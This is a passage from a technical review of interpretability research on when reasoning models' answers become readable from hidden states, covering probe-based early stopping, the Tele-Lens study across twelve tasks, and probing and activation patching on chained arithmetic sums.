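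A high probe score does not guarantee that the model will keep an answer. In the Python example, the probe gave a score of 90% to an answer that the model rejected after further reasoning.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

If a model often has its answer long before it stops writing, a probe could shorten the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues stopped each response as soon as the probe's probability for one answer choice passed a threshold, and took that choice as the answer. They scored these answers against the correct ones, not against the answers the model would have given if it had finished.

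This only works if the probe is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. R1's probes were well calibrated on both sets of questions. GPT-OSS's were well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA.

Boppana and colleagues give the following results in their own online summary. The threshold for R1 was 95%.

| Model and questions | Tokens saved (%) | Accuracy kept (% of the full response's) |
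|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 33.4 | 100.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 61.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA | 26.1 | 98.2 |

The published figures are inconsistent. The abstract by Boppana and colleagues gives token savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. For R1 on MMLU at a 95% confidence threshold, the body of the paper gives a saving of 80%, but the summary gives 68%. For GPQA, the body reports a saving of 40%, but at a lower threshold of 80% and with 97% of the accuracy kept. A cautious reading is that stopping R1 at 95% confidence saves at least two thirds of the tokens on MMLU and about a third on GPQA. The apparent gain in accuracy on GPQA is about one question out of 157.

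A saving of a third on GPQA also qualifies the claim that the reasoning there is genuine. The performativity rate is an average, and on some questions the probe became confident well before the end. Scalena and colleagues found a similar saving in GPT-OSS 20B with a different kind of probe, which predicts whether the model's current answer will be its last. After training on maths problems, this probe saved 35% of the reasoning tokens on GPQA with a small loss of accuracy. They excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the saving does not come from trivial questions.

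At 95% confidence, about one answer in twenty is wrong, and reasoning past the stopping point can correct some of these errors. On MMLU, stopping early reduced R1's accuracy by about 3%.

### Recall or several steps?

Boppana and colleagues think the two sets differ because MMLU questions mostly need recall, while GPQA questions need several steps of reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not sort the questions by the number of steps, so they have not tested it.

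The description of MMLU seems broadly right, since even subjects that sound like reasoning can mostly test memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of an MMLU question on logical fallacies that largely tests whether one remembers the definition of *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, the fallacy of treating a claim as true because nobody has disproved it. But MMLU also has questions in mathematics and formal logic, and nobody would answer all of those from memory. If the explanation is correct, the probes should do worse on these subjects early in the response. Breaking the results down by subject would be a simple way to test this.

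GPQA is less clear-cut. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, combined ten sets of science questions, including GPQA, and found that some questions took little deduction once the model had recalled the relevant fact. One of these asks which of four molecules has a certain symmetry, and the model can answer it by checking each option in turn. Other questions need more steps. One gives a mass of potassium chlorate, and the model must calculate the amount of substance, then the oxygen released, and then work through a reaction with an unnamed metal.

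They also took short factual statements from models' reasoning and added them to the questions. With these statements, ordinary instruction-tuned models could score at least 10% higher than versions of themselves trained to reason. They conclude that retrieving the right knowledge is a major bottleneck. A GPQA answer may therefore be unreadable at the start because the model has not yet retrieved the fact it needs, even if few steps remain after that. The evidence is not conclusive, because choosing the relevant facts is part of solving a problem, and the models were given facts that had already been chosen.

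Difficulty can also lower an early score, even when a question needs no extra steps. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the entry for this test in a public collection of model evaluations, reports that experts with PhD-level knowledge of a field reach only 65% on its questions. Suppose a model ends with B in 60% of its runs on a hard question and with another option in the rest. No probe that reads the hidden states before the reasoning starts can then predict the final answer to that question more than 60% of the time. Boppana and colleagues sampled responses with some randomness, so this limit could account for part of the gap between MMLU and GPQA.

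A question's difficulty also depends on the model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to MMLU questions start near chance and become readable late, much as R1's do on GPQA. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning the best models now score too high for it to distinguish them. Those models' answers to the same graduate science questions could well be readable much earlier than R1's were.

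Both sets of questions offer four options, so the answer format does not explain the contrast. The format does limit how far the result generalizes, because the probe only has to identify a letter, and a model can favour one letter by ruling out the others without having fully worked out the answer.

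## Twelve tasks compared with one probe

MMLU and GPQA questions differ in both difficulty and the number of steps they need, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. Comparing more tasks requires a probe that works the same way on all of them. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built such a probe and ran it on twelve tasks, from counting digits to commonsense questions (*No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, later retitled *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*).

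### How Tele-Lens works

The probe, called Tele-Lens, turns a single hidden state into a prediction in the model's own vocabulary. If $h$ is the hidden state at one token and one layer, the probe computes

$$\tilde{h} = \mathrm{GeLU}(hA)\,B, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{h}L).$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the hidden state from 5,120 numbers (in the larger of the two models) to 256. GeLU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. $B$ then expands the result back to the hidden state's original size. $L$ is the matrix the model itself uses to score possible next tokens, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

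The probe learns to predict the model's final answer, which has to be a single token, such as a letter, a digit or the word "even". Twenty tokens cover the answers to all twelve tasks. Xu and colleagues trained one probe per layer on hidden states from all the tasks together. The probes worked best on layers between the middle and the top, so the team focused on layer 48 of 64 in one model and layer 21 of 28 in the other.

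### The tasks and the two models

Three tasks require an explicit procedure with many steps. Parity, the even-or-odd counting task, uses rows of 5 to 100 digits. In Cycle, the model gets a list of arrows between points, which form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and must say whether a path connects two of the points. In Subsum, it gets up to 50 numbers and must give the last digit of the largest sum it can make without using two neighbouring numbers. A program generated these problems so that the possible answers were equally common.

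Five more tasks need several steps that the question does not spell out: GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH and AIME, logic-grid puzzles (Zebra), and deductions from long stories (MuSR). The remaining four test knowledge and reading comprehension: MMLU, GPQA, CommonsenseQA (which asks, for example, what is likely to happen to trees in a drought), and QuALITY (which asks about stories and supplies relevant excerpts).

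One of the models was Qwen3-32B, which can run with its reasoning switched on or off. The other was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Xu and colleagues trained on these twelve tasks by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in the right format. Its chains of thought are about an eighth as long as Qwen3-32B's and much more regular. Because of this training, Xu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on how far ahead a model could plan on these tasks.

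### Parity, digit by digit

At the start of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy was close to chance on Parity, Cycle and Subsum. To find out when the parity answer becomes readable, Xu and colleagues applied the probe after the model counted each digit near the end of the row. The table shows the average probability the probe assigned to the final answer, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing.

| Last digit counted so far | Specially trained model | Qwen3-32B |
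|---|---|---|
| Fourth from the end | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Third from the end | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Second from the end | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Final digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest reading after the final digit | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When one digit is left to check, the model has written the count so far, and the remaining digit is in the question. The model could get the answer by checking that digit and updating the count, but the probe still does no better than guessing. Once the model has counted the final digit, the probe can read the answer almost perfectly.

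The flat readings do not mean that the model has lost track of its count. Suppose a model knows the count so far but does not look ahead. If $k$ digits remain and each is the target digit with probability $q$, the count so far has the same parity as the final count with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+(1-2q)^k\right).$$

In the two rows that Xu and colleagues print, the target digit makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14. If that is typical, $q$ is near one half, and even the exact count so far would give the right answer only about half the time until the last digit. If all ten digits were equally common, $q$ would be 0.1, and the count so far would be right 90% of the time with one digit left. The flat readings therefore suggest that the model has not combined its count with the digits still to come, even when there is only one.

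The Cycle task follows the same pattern. In the examples Xu and colleagues show, the answer becomes readable only after the model has traced a complete path to the target or returned to its starting point.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rises sharply within the first few tokens. Qwen3-32B tends to open with stock phrases such as "Okay, let's see", which contain nothing about the problem, so this early signal must come from the model's processing of the question. The probe also finds an early signal on MMLU.

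### Skipping the reasoning when the early signal is confident

Xu and colleagues plot the early accuracies as curves, but their second experiment gives a number for each task. They let the model write five tokens of reasoning and measured how evenly the probe spread its probability over the 20 possible answers. They used the entropy $H$, as in the forecasting experiment, but divided it by its largest possible value, so that $\bar{H} = H/\ln 20$ runs from 0 to 1. If any of the first readings fell below a threshold, they stopped the reasoning and had the model itself answer directly. They made this decision at the start of the response, whereas Boppana and colleagues could stop at any point.

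A threshold of 0.1 requires the probe to give one answer a probability of at least about 91%. The table shows how often each model skipped its reasoning at that threshold, next to the accuracy of Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Direct answering, Qwen3-32B | Chain of thought, Qwen3-32B | Skipped, Qwen3-32B | Skipped, specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
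| Parity | 46.8 | 80.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle | 45.4 | 96.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Subsum | 8.4 | 94.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 | 97.9 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH | 39.3 | 97.7 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME | 33.3 | 76.7 | 0 | 0 |
| MuSR | 55.8 | 65.5 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Zebra | 50.6 | 90.2 | 0 | 18.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 82.3 | 16.2 | 40.2 |
| MMLU | 78.8 | 91.4 | 12.4 | 30.4 |
| QuALITY | 92.6 | 97.3 | 3.2 | 55.6 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 63.8 | 1.2 | 7.0 |

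The zeros for Parity are stronger evidence than they seem, because the threshold is easier to meet on a task with two answers. A probe that gives "even" and "odd" equal probability has an $\bar{H}$ of 0.23, compared with 0.54 for one that gives five options equal probability. When Xu and colleagues relaxed the threshold to 0.2, a probability of 71% on one answer was enough to meet it on a two-answer task. The specially trained model then skipped its reasoning on 65% of CommonsenseQA questions, but still never on Parity or mathematics problems.

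Zebra fits this pattern less well. Its puzzles need a chain of deductions, and Qwen3-32B gains almost 40 points from reasoning about them, yet the specially trained model skipped more of them than of the GPQA questions. Some puzzles may have a clue that nearly gives away the answer, or the model may have learned shortcuts during its training on the task. Xu and colleagues do not examine either possibility. They class GPQA as a knowledge task, but in Qwen3-32B it looks more like the multi-step tasks, with a large gain from reasoning and few confident early readings.

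Skipping reasoning reduced accuracy only slightly overall, mostly because the models seldom skipped. At the 0.1 threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped 2.8% of its reasoning on average across the tasks and lost 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. The specially trained model skipped 13.3% and lost 0.47 points, or roughly 3.5 points on the questions where it skipped. At the looser threshold, it skipped 21.6% and lost 1.42 points, or more than 6 points on the skipped questions. A confident early reading is a fairly good sign that the model can answer directly, but on some of these questions the reasoning would have corrected a mistake.

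### What the answer format contributes

In earlier experiments, many of the questions whose answers could be read early had lettered options, while the chained sums did not. The format could therefore have caused the difference, since picking a letter is easier than producing a number. The twelve tasks allow a direct check. GSM8K, MATH and AIME normally require free-form answers, but Tele-Lens needs a fixed set of answers, so Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four wrong options for each problem. The mathematics problems then had five lettered options, the same number as CommonsenseQA.

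The tasks still differed when their formats were nearly the same. The specially trained model had a confident early reading on 40.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and on none of the mathematics problems. Lettered options alone are therefore not enough to make an answer readable early, and neither are two-way answers. Cycle asks for "YES" or "NO", as Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions did, but early readings of its answers are near chance, while the anachronism answers were almost perfectly readable in advance.

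Even for knowledge questions with lettered options, a probe cannot always read the answer early. Han and colleagues tried to reproduce the MMLU result on a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, also with an attention probe. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe identified the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter, a difference that could easily be chance. By the end, its accuracy reached 91.5%. They had only 670 completed responses and do not think their result contradicts that of Boppana and colleagues, who also found that probe accuracy rose late in small models.

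The options in the two kinds of task still differ in that a machine wrote the wrong ones for the mathematics problems. Wrong options can give away the right one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, an extension of MMLU with extra machine-written options, where guessing gives 10%. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options written by different language models resemble one another but generally not those written by people, so a correct answer from another source may stand out.

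One of the MATH problems in the study shows how such a leak can work. It asks for four numbers, and each of the five options is a set of four. GPT-4.1 made most of the wrong options by altering parts of the right one, so the right numbers recur across the options. The first number is 1 in every option, the second is −16 in three of them, the third is 4 in two and −4 in two others, and the fourth is 43 in three. Someone who saw only the options could take the most common number in each position, which gives 1, −16, either 4 or −4, and 43. Only two of the five options match this pattern, and one of those is correct.

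A leak of this kind would make the mathematics answers easier to read early, because a model could narrow down the options without doing the calculation. That would shrink the contrast with CommonsenseQA, so a leak cannot explain why the mathematics problems never produced a confident early reading. Models also do not necessarily use every clue in the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models did better than guessing when they saw only the options, but that training a model to reason improved its accuracy more on full questions than on options alone.

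Question format affects how well models answer without reasoning. On the hardest MATH problems, Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored much higher when given answer options than when it had to write its own answer, mostly because it picked correct options for problems it could not solve without them. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same questions in different formats and found that models could answer with no visible working much more easily when the question listed the candidate answers. Options may therefore contribute to the early signal on knowledge questions by letting the model recognise an answer it would struggle to produce. Testing this would mean removing the options from CommonsenseQA, but Tele-Lens only works with a fixed set of answers.

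### A rough impression or an imperfect reading?

The early readings are mostly less accurate than direct answering, so Xu and colleagues conclude that early hidden states hold a "pattern-matching gist" of the answer rather than the result of reasoning the model has already completed. If the model had finished reasoning internally, the early readings should be about as accurate as its answers after a full chain of thought, but they are much less accurate.

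They also tested whether the probe could predict the length of the reasoning, which might be possible if the model had planned it. The predictions worked for Parity and Subsum, but in those tasks the length of the reasoning depends mostly on the length of the input, which is available before the reasoning starts. They did not work for Cycle, where the length depends on the path between the two points and the model has to trace that path to find its length. Predictions for most other tasks were also unreliable.

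The gap between early readings and direct answering might also exist because the probe misses some of what the model has computed. Tele-Lens reads one position at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that pooling many positions made a large difference. The training data also contained few early tokens. For Qwen3-32B, Xu and colleagues kept a random 5% of the tokens in each training response, so fewer than one response in four contributed any of its first five tokens. The probe therefore learned to read answers mainly from later positions, where the model may represent them differently.

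The QuALITY results give some reason to take this seriously. Qwen3-32B gets 92.6% of these questions right when it answers directly, yet the probe was confident on only 3.2% of them. In the specially trained model, a probe of the same design was confident on 55.6%. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* also reports that simple probes on a model's hidden states at the prompt can predict the multiple-choice answer at the end of its response.

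However, the model may not have worked out the answer at the point where the probe is applied. It has to answer immediately when reasoning is switched off, but when reasoning is switched on, it first writes something like "Okay" and doesn't need the answer yet. In that case, even a perfect probe could do worse than direct answering.

The direct-answering scores may reflect a little written reasoning. Lei and colleagues found that models with reasoning switched off often still write a step or two before answering, even when told to give only the final option. If Qwen3-32B sometimes did this, its direct answers had an advantage over the early readings.

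An imperfect probe matters much less for Parity than for the word problems. When Qwen3-32B answers directly, it scores 46.8% on Parity, no better than guessing, so there is no sign of an early answer for a better probe to find. On the GSM8K word problems it scores 49%, compared with 20% for guessing. The model can therefore work out something about these answers without written reasoning, and a better probe might detect some of it before the reasoning starts.

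## When each intermediate value appears in a chained sum

Unlike a parity problem, which has a single answer to look for, a chained sum has a value at every step, so researchers can find out when each value becomes readable and whether the model has done part of the calculation before it starts writing. Kudo and colleagues did this for nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

The problems come in five levels. Every value is a single digit, and the real problems use varying letters and both addition and subtraction. Three solved examples in the prompt show the model how to set out its working.

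| Level | Example | Operations needed | Special feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | B is given |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | Equations in the order of solving |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | Equations in reverse order |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 2 | C is not needed |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | Reverse order |

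With a separate probe for every position, layer and variable, there are thousands of accuracy scores to summarise. Kudo and colleagues count a value as present from the first position at which the probe on at least one layer exceeds 90% accuracy:

$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t : \max_l \mathrm{acc}(t,l,v) > 0.9\,\}.$$

Position 0 is the first token of the chain of thought, so a negative $t^*$ means the value was readable while the model was still processing the question.

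### A Level 3 problem, token by token

The table follows Qwen2.5-7B through the Level 3 example. "B = 2 + 3," takes up eight positions because the model's tokenizer makes the space before a digit a separate token.

| Positions | Text | What the probes can read |
|---|---|---|
| −18 to −12 | A = 1 + B, | Neither value (B has no value yet) |
| −11 to −4 | B = 2 + 3; | B in about half of cases, A no better than guessing |
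| −3 to −1 | A = ? | Neither value above 90% |
| 0 to 6 | A = 1 + B, | Neither value above 90% |
| 7 to 14 | B = 2 + 3, | Neither value above 90% |
| 15 to 19 | B = 5, | B passes 90% at the equals sign |
| 20 to 26 | A = 1 + B, | A still below the threshold |
| 27 to 34 | A = 1 + 5, | A still below the threshold |
| 35 to 38 | A = 6 | A passes 85% at the letter A and 90% at the equals sign |

Both values cross the threshold just before the model has to write them. By position 13, the model has copied out "2 + 3", which is enough to compute B, but B does not pass 90% until three tokens later. The same happens with A after the model has written "1 + 5". On Level 5, C, B and A each become readable at the letter or equals sign just before their digit. All nine models reach the threshold in the same two equations on Level 3. Raising or lowering the threshold by five points makes little difference,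 except that the smallest model, Llama3.2-3B, never reaches 95% for A.

### The scores before and during the reasoning

The next table shows the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, sorted by the number of operations each value takes. It also includes scores from an earlier version of the same work, first posted in 2024 and revised in April 2025. All scores are percentages.

| Value | Operations | Before reasoning, published version | Before reasoning, earlier version | During reasoning, published version |
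|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Level 1, A (final) | 1 | 35.8 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Level 2, A | 1 | 49.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Level 3, B | 1 | 50.5 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Level 4, B | 1 | 47.7 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Level 4, C (not needed) | 1 | 43.7 | 99.1 | 23.7 |
| Level 5, C | 1 | 50.6 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Level 2, B (final) | 2 | 21.6 | 52.1 | 94.7 |
| Level 3, A (final) | 2 | 17.9 | 54.7 | 97.4 |
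| Level 4, A (final) | 2 | 17.2 | 46.0 | 100 |
| Level 5, B | 2 | 22.6 | 49.0 | 100 |
| Level 5, A (final) | 3 | 18.1 | 25.1 | 100 |

In the published version, a value that takes two or three operations to compute scores 17 to 23% before the model reasons, and one that takes a single operation mostly scores around 50%. A digit stated in the question can be read every time. The order of the equations matters little, since Levels 2 and 3 give nearly the same scores for the same number of operations.

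### What a guess would score

We can calculate the right baseline for the final answer. It is above 10%, because additions tend to give large digits and subtractions tend to give small ones.

Take A = d + B, where d is a digit in the question and A must not exceed 9. There are 55 valid pairs of d and B, and ten of them give A = 9. For A = d − B there are again 55 valid pairs, and ten of them give A = 0. If all valid pairs are equally likely, a probe that guesses 9 after a plus and 0 after a minus will be right in

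$$\frac{10}{55} = \frac{2}{11} \approx 18.2\%$$

of cases. Knowing d as well does not help. If the equation is A = 1 + B, then A can be any digit from 1 to 9 with equal probability, and 9 is as good a guess as any.

The measured scores are very close to this. On Level 3, as on Level 5, five of the models have the same score for A (17.8% on Level 3). The probes may be basing their predictions on the operator, or they may always predict one digit that is common in the test problems. Either way, in most models they find no sign of the final answer to a two-step or three-step sum before the reasoning starts. Llama3.1-8B, at 26.0%, and Yi1.5-34B, at 22.4%, score slightly higher than the rest.

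The baseline for one-step values was about 20% in Merin's replication, so a score of 50% is well above guessing. Scores vary between models, though. On Level 3, for example, B scores 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B and 28.9% in the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo.

### Why the two versions disagree

The earlier version of *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) concluded that models solve one-step subproblems before the chain of thought begins and leave only the multi-step calculations for later. The published version concludes that models compute even the sub-answers while they write. Both versions use the same kinds of models and problems, and differ mainly in how the researchers divided the problems between training and testing the probes.

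Only 110 additions and subtractions of two digits have a single-digit result. In the earlier version, the same ones could occur in both the training and the test problems. A probe that had seen "2 + 3" hundreds of times could learn that hidden states containing a 2, a plus and a 3 go with the label 5, even if the model had not added anything. For the published version, Kudo and colleagues made sure that no expression appeared in both sets. A probe can then recognise the result 5 in "2 + 3" only if the model encodes it the same way as the 5 in, say, "7 − 2". With this change, the score for B on Level 3 fell from 99.7% to 50.5%.

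With the stricter split, the same kind of probe still reaches 100% at the equals signs in the chain, so the split does not prevent probes from reading values in general. Much of the earlier score therefore probably came from the probes computing the sums themselves.

The two versions agree that the model does not have the multi-step values before it starts to write. They disagree about the one-step values, but a score of 50% is too low to call these "solved" and too high to call them "not computed at all". The 90% threshold hides this because it sorts every value into present or absent.

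### What it means to read a value half the time

A score of 50% could come about in several ways. The model might work out B completely in some problems and not at all in others. If the probe then guesses correctly in 20% of the remaining cases, the share $p$ of problems with a fully computed B follows from

$$p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.505,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.38$. Alternatively, the model might have a rough idea of B in every problem. A probe that can always narrow the value down to two equally likely digits also scores 50%. A third possibility is that the model has only gathered the two digits in one place, and the probe combines them well enough to be right half the time, even on expressions it has not seen.

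Merin's experiments favour the last explanation. They use pairs of problems that differ in one chosen digit, and the model writes only the results ("B = 5, A = 6"). Merin replaced the hidden state at the end of B's equation in the question with the state from the other problem in the pair. In 96% of pairs, the model then wrote the other problem's value for B. Replacing only the part of the state that encodes a digit copied from the equation had the same effect in 96% of pairs. Replacing the part that encodes B itself, with the copied digit removed, changed the written value in 2%. The model seems to carry the inputs to the sum forward and do the addition when it needs the result.

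Models can produce intermediate results without writing them down. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applied the output matrix of Llama 3.2-3B to its inner layers while the model processed arithmetic expressions. In 2,799 of 4,401 prompts, or 64%, the intermediate result was the top-scoring token at some layer between the 16th and the 27th. For chained sums, the question is whether the model computes intermediate results before the chain of thought when it could also compute them later.

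### The variable that nobody needs

Level 4 includes an equation for C, which has no bearing on A. No probe reaches 90% for C in any model, before or during the reasoning. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the models may skip values they do not need. In the earlier version, the score for C was 99.1% before the reasoning, and they concluded the opposite, that the model calculates every value and then ignores those it cannot use.

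The published scores give little support to either reading. Before the reasoning, C scores 43.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, and B, which the model does need, scores 47.7%. In Qwen2.5-32B, C is slightly ahead, 64.4% to 62.8%. In the other models, C is 4 to 13 points behind. The large difference appears only during the chain, where the model writes out B's value and never mentions C.

Another of their tests counts against the idea that the model skips C on purpose. The three solved examples always include an unneeded third variable, so the model could learn from them to ignore it. When Kudo and colleagues replaced them with 50 randomly generated examples, which give no such hint, C still scored 43.3%. A simpler account is that the model treats B and C much alike while it processes the question and finishes only the one it has to write.

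### Which written step the answer depends on

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to find out what each written digit depends on. They copied hidden states from one run of a model into another and checked whether the output changed.

Suppose a model is solving A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, where the answer is 6. The researchers have saved its hidden states from another problem, A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, where the answer is 7. They overwrite the states of one equation with the saved ones, four layers at a time. The text of the question and the working doesn't change, and the model generates only the next digit. This patch succeeds if the model generates the digit from the other problem. They repeated this on 2,000 Level 3 problems for each part of the text and each of three digits in the chain.

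| Digit the model writes (Qwen2.5-7B) | Patching changes it at | Patching has almost no effect at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in "B = 5" | "B = 2 + 3" in the chain | "B = 2 + 3" in the question |
| 5 in "A = 1 + 5" | "B = 5" in the chain | "B = 2 + 3" in the question or the chain |
| 6 in "A = 6" | The last part of the chain | The question |

Patches within the equation that the model is currently writing also work. In the second row, which is the most informative, changing the equation "B = 2 + 3" does not change the result. It should if the model added 2 and 3 again to write "A = 1 + 5", so the model apparently takes the 5 from the step where it wrote "B = 5". Each step depends on the most recent place where the necessary number appears.

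The results for the question are weaker evidence than they look, because the written text stays fixed. When the model writes "B = 5", its own copy of "B = 2 + 3" is right before it, with the original digits, and can override whatever the patch changed further back. In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues patched the last two tokens of B's equation in the question, from layer 12 upwards. The model gave the other problem's answer in 100% of cases when it was free to write its own working, but its answer never changed when they made it keep the original working. This shows that the states in the question affect the answer through what the model writes.

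The definition of success also misses some effects on the final answer. If a patch carried only the other problem's B = 6 into the first problem, the model would calculate 2 + 6 = 8, and the patch would count as a failure because 8 is the answer to neither problem. This does not affect the first two rows, where the relevant digit is B's own value. The pattern is less clean outside the main Qwen models. In the Yi, Llama and Mistral models, and in Qwen2.5-Math, the value written for B also depends weakly on the question.

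*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reversed the procedure, patching single hidden states from a chain of thought into a run in which the model answered directly. On average across its tasks, 17% of the states were enough to recover the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Most positions in a chain do not carry enough information to determine the answer on their own, as the Level 3 results also suggest.

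### With less room to write, more is readable early

Kudo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on two-step problems in two shorter formats. The model writes only the results in one format and answers directly in the other. Solved examples in the prompt show it which format to use.

| What the model writes | Correct answers (%) | B before writing (%) | A before writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 100 | 50.5 | 17.9 |
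| "B = 5, A = 6" | 99.5 | 69.7 | 34.8 |
| "A = 6" | 77.8 | 69.1 | 40.8 |

In the shorter formats, both values are more readable before the model writes anything. The score for A doubles, although the sums are just as long, so the 17.9% in the full format is probably not the limit of what the model can do before it writes. The model can answer most of these two-step sums directly, so it can handle their serial depth (the number of operations that have to follow one another). When the examples show that there will be room for full working, the model seems to leave more of the calculation until it writes.

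Even in direct answering, much of the calculation happens late. The best probe score for A is 40.8% within the question and rises to 80.7% in the few tokens before the answer, close to the model's own accuracy of 77.8%. Kudo and colleagues conclude that when a model cannot solve a problem, its hidden states may contain no readable answer either. This fits the results for Llama3.2-3B, which solves 38% of Level 5 problems. The probes read the correct value of A in at most 44% of them, even during the reasoning.

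### Could the numbers be there in a form that linear probes miss?

A low score might only mean that the probe was designed for the wrong kind of code. There is good evidence that models do not store numbers along a straight scale. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) examined the lists of numbers that models assign to number tokens before the first layer. A probe built from sine waves recovered the values more accurately than a straight-line regression. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found the same wave-like code further inside a range of models, for numbers in ordinary sentences.

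The result that seems most damaging to linear probes comes from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. Its researchers gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327 + 471 =" and tried to read the first digit of the result at the equals sign. Their linear probe did badly at every layer. A circular probe did well, reaching about 92% in the last layers. It projects the hidden state $x$ onto a plane and turns the angle into a digit:

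$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}.$$

The ten digits are arranged around a circle like the hours on a clock, with 9 next to 0. An angle of 180 degrees, for example, stands for 5.

However, the probe that failed differs from the ones Kudo and colleagues used. It computes a single number, $w \cdot x + b$, and rounds it to the nearest digit, which works only if the digits lie in order along a line. Digits on a circle do not, and 2 and 8, for example, fall on the same point along the axis through 0. Kudo and colleagues' probes have a separate row of weights for each digit, so they can read a circle by pointing each row towards its own digit. The study in which the single-number probe failed also tested a probe of this type, logistic regression, which did about as well as the circular probe and a small neural network. A circular code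 alone would therefore not have hidden the values from Kudo and colleagues' probes.

Their probes can still miss information for other reasons. In Merin's replication, ordinary probes read the copied digit with only 59% accuracy, while a comparison of minimal pairs identified it every time. A value can therefore be fully present and still score well below the 90% threshold. This makes the scores of around 50% hard to interpret, and the 18% for final answers does not strictly prove that the hidden states contain nothing about them.

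A more flexible probe may do the sum itself, which was also the problem with the earlier version. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* includes a check for this. At the fifth layer, small neural networks could read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, yet no probe could read the result until much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to do it as soon as the digits were available. The researchers think the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model has already computed.

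All of these readings were taken at equals signs, where the model is about to write the number. No published study appears to have applied a circular or wave-based probe to a chained sum before the reasoning starts. Merin's minimal pairs come closest because they directly test the states within the question. In those tests, the model used a copied digit and hardly used B. Xu and colleagues ran a nonlinear probe on twelve tasks, and it also covered the first tokens of the reasoning, but on mathematics problems it was used to predict the letter of the correct option rather than the intermediate values.

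## Why one pass can recall a fact but not finish a long calculation

Before the model began writing out its working, Kudo and colleagues' probes did worse on values that took more additions, although each addition was easy. Those values require more steps that depend on earlier results, and a single pass can carry out only a limited number of such steps in sequence.

### Counting the steps that have to wait

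Serial depth is the number of steps in a task that must happen in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. The sports task takes two lookups and a comparison, but the lookups can happen at the same time, so its serial depth is two. The chained sum A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 also takes three operations, but finding C, then B, then A has a serial depth of three. Solved this way, a chain of $k$ such operations has a serial depth of $k$.

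A pass has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can only use what earlier layers have produced. Suppose one addition takes four layers, some to bring the two numbers together and some to combine them. A model with 28 layers can then finish at most seven additions in a pass if each one needs the previous result. It cannot finish ten, however wide its layers are. Each layer also has its own weights. If a model has learned to add digits in layers 12 to 15, it cannot run those layers again on the result in the same pass, so later layers must also have learned to add.

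Writing a token gets around both limits. Once the model has written "C = 3", the 3 is an ordinary input token, and the next pass starts from the bottom layer with that result already computed. The same layers can now add again. A chain of $k$ additions takes $k$ rounds of writing, but no pass has to do more than one addition.

The written token is the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom. Later passes can also use the hidden states at earlier tokens, but that information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that filler tokens, because their content is fixed, give a model more positions to work on at once but no more depth. This explains why strings of dots did not raise accuracy in Lanham and colleagues' experiment.

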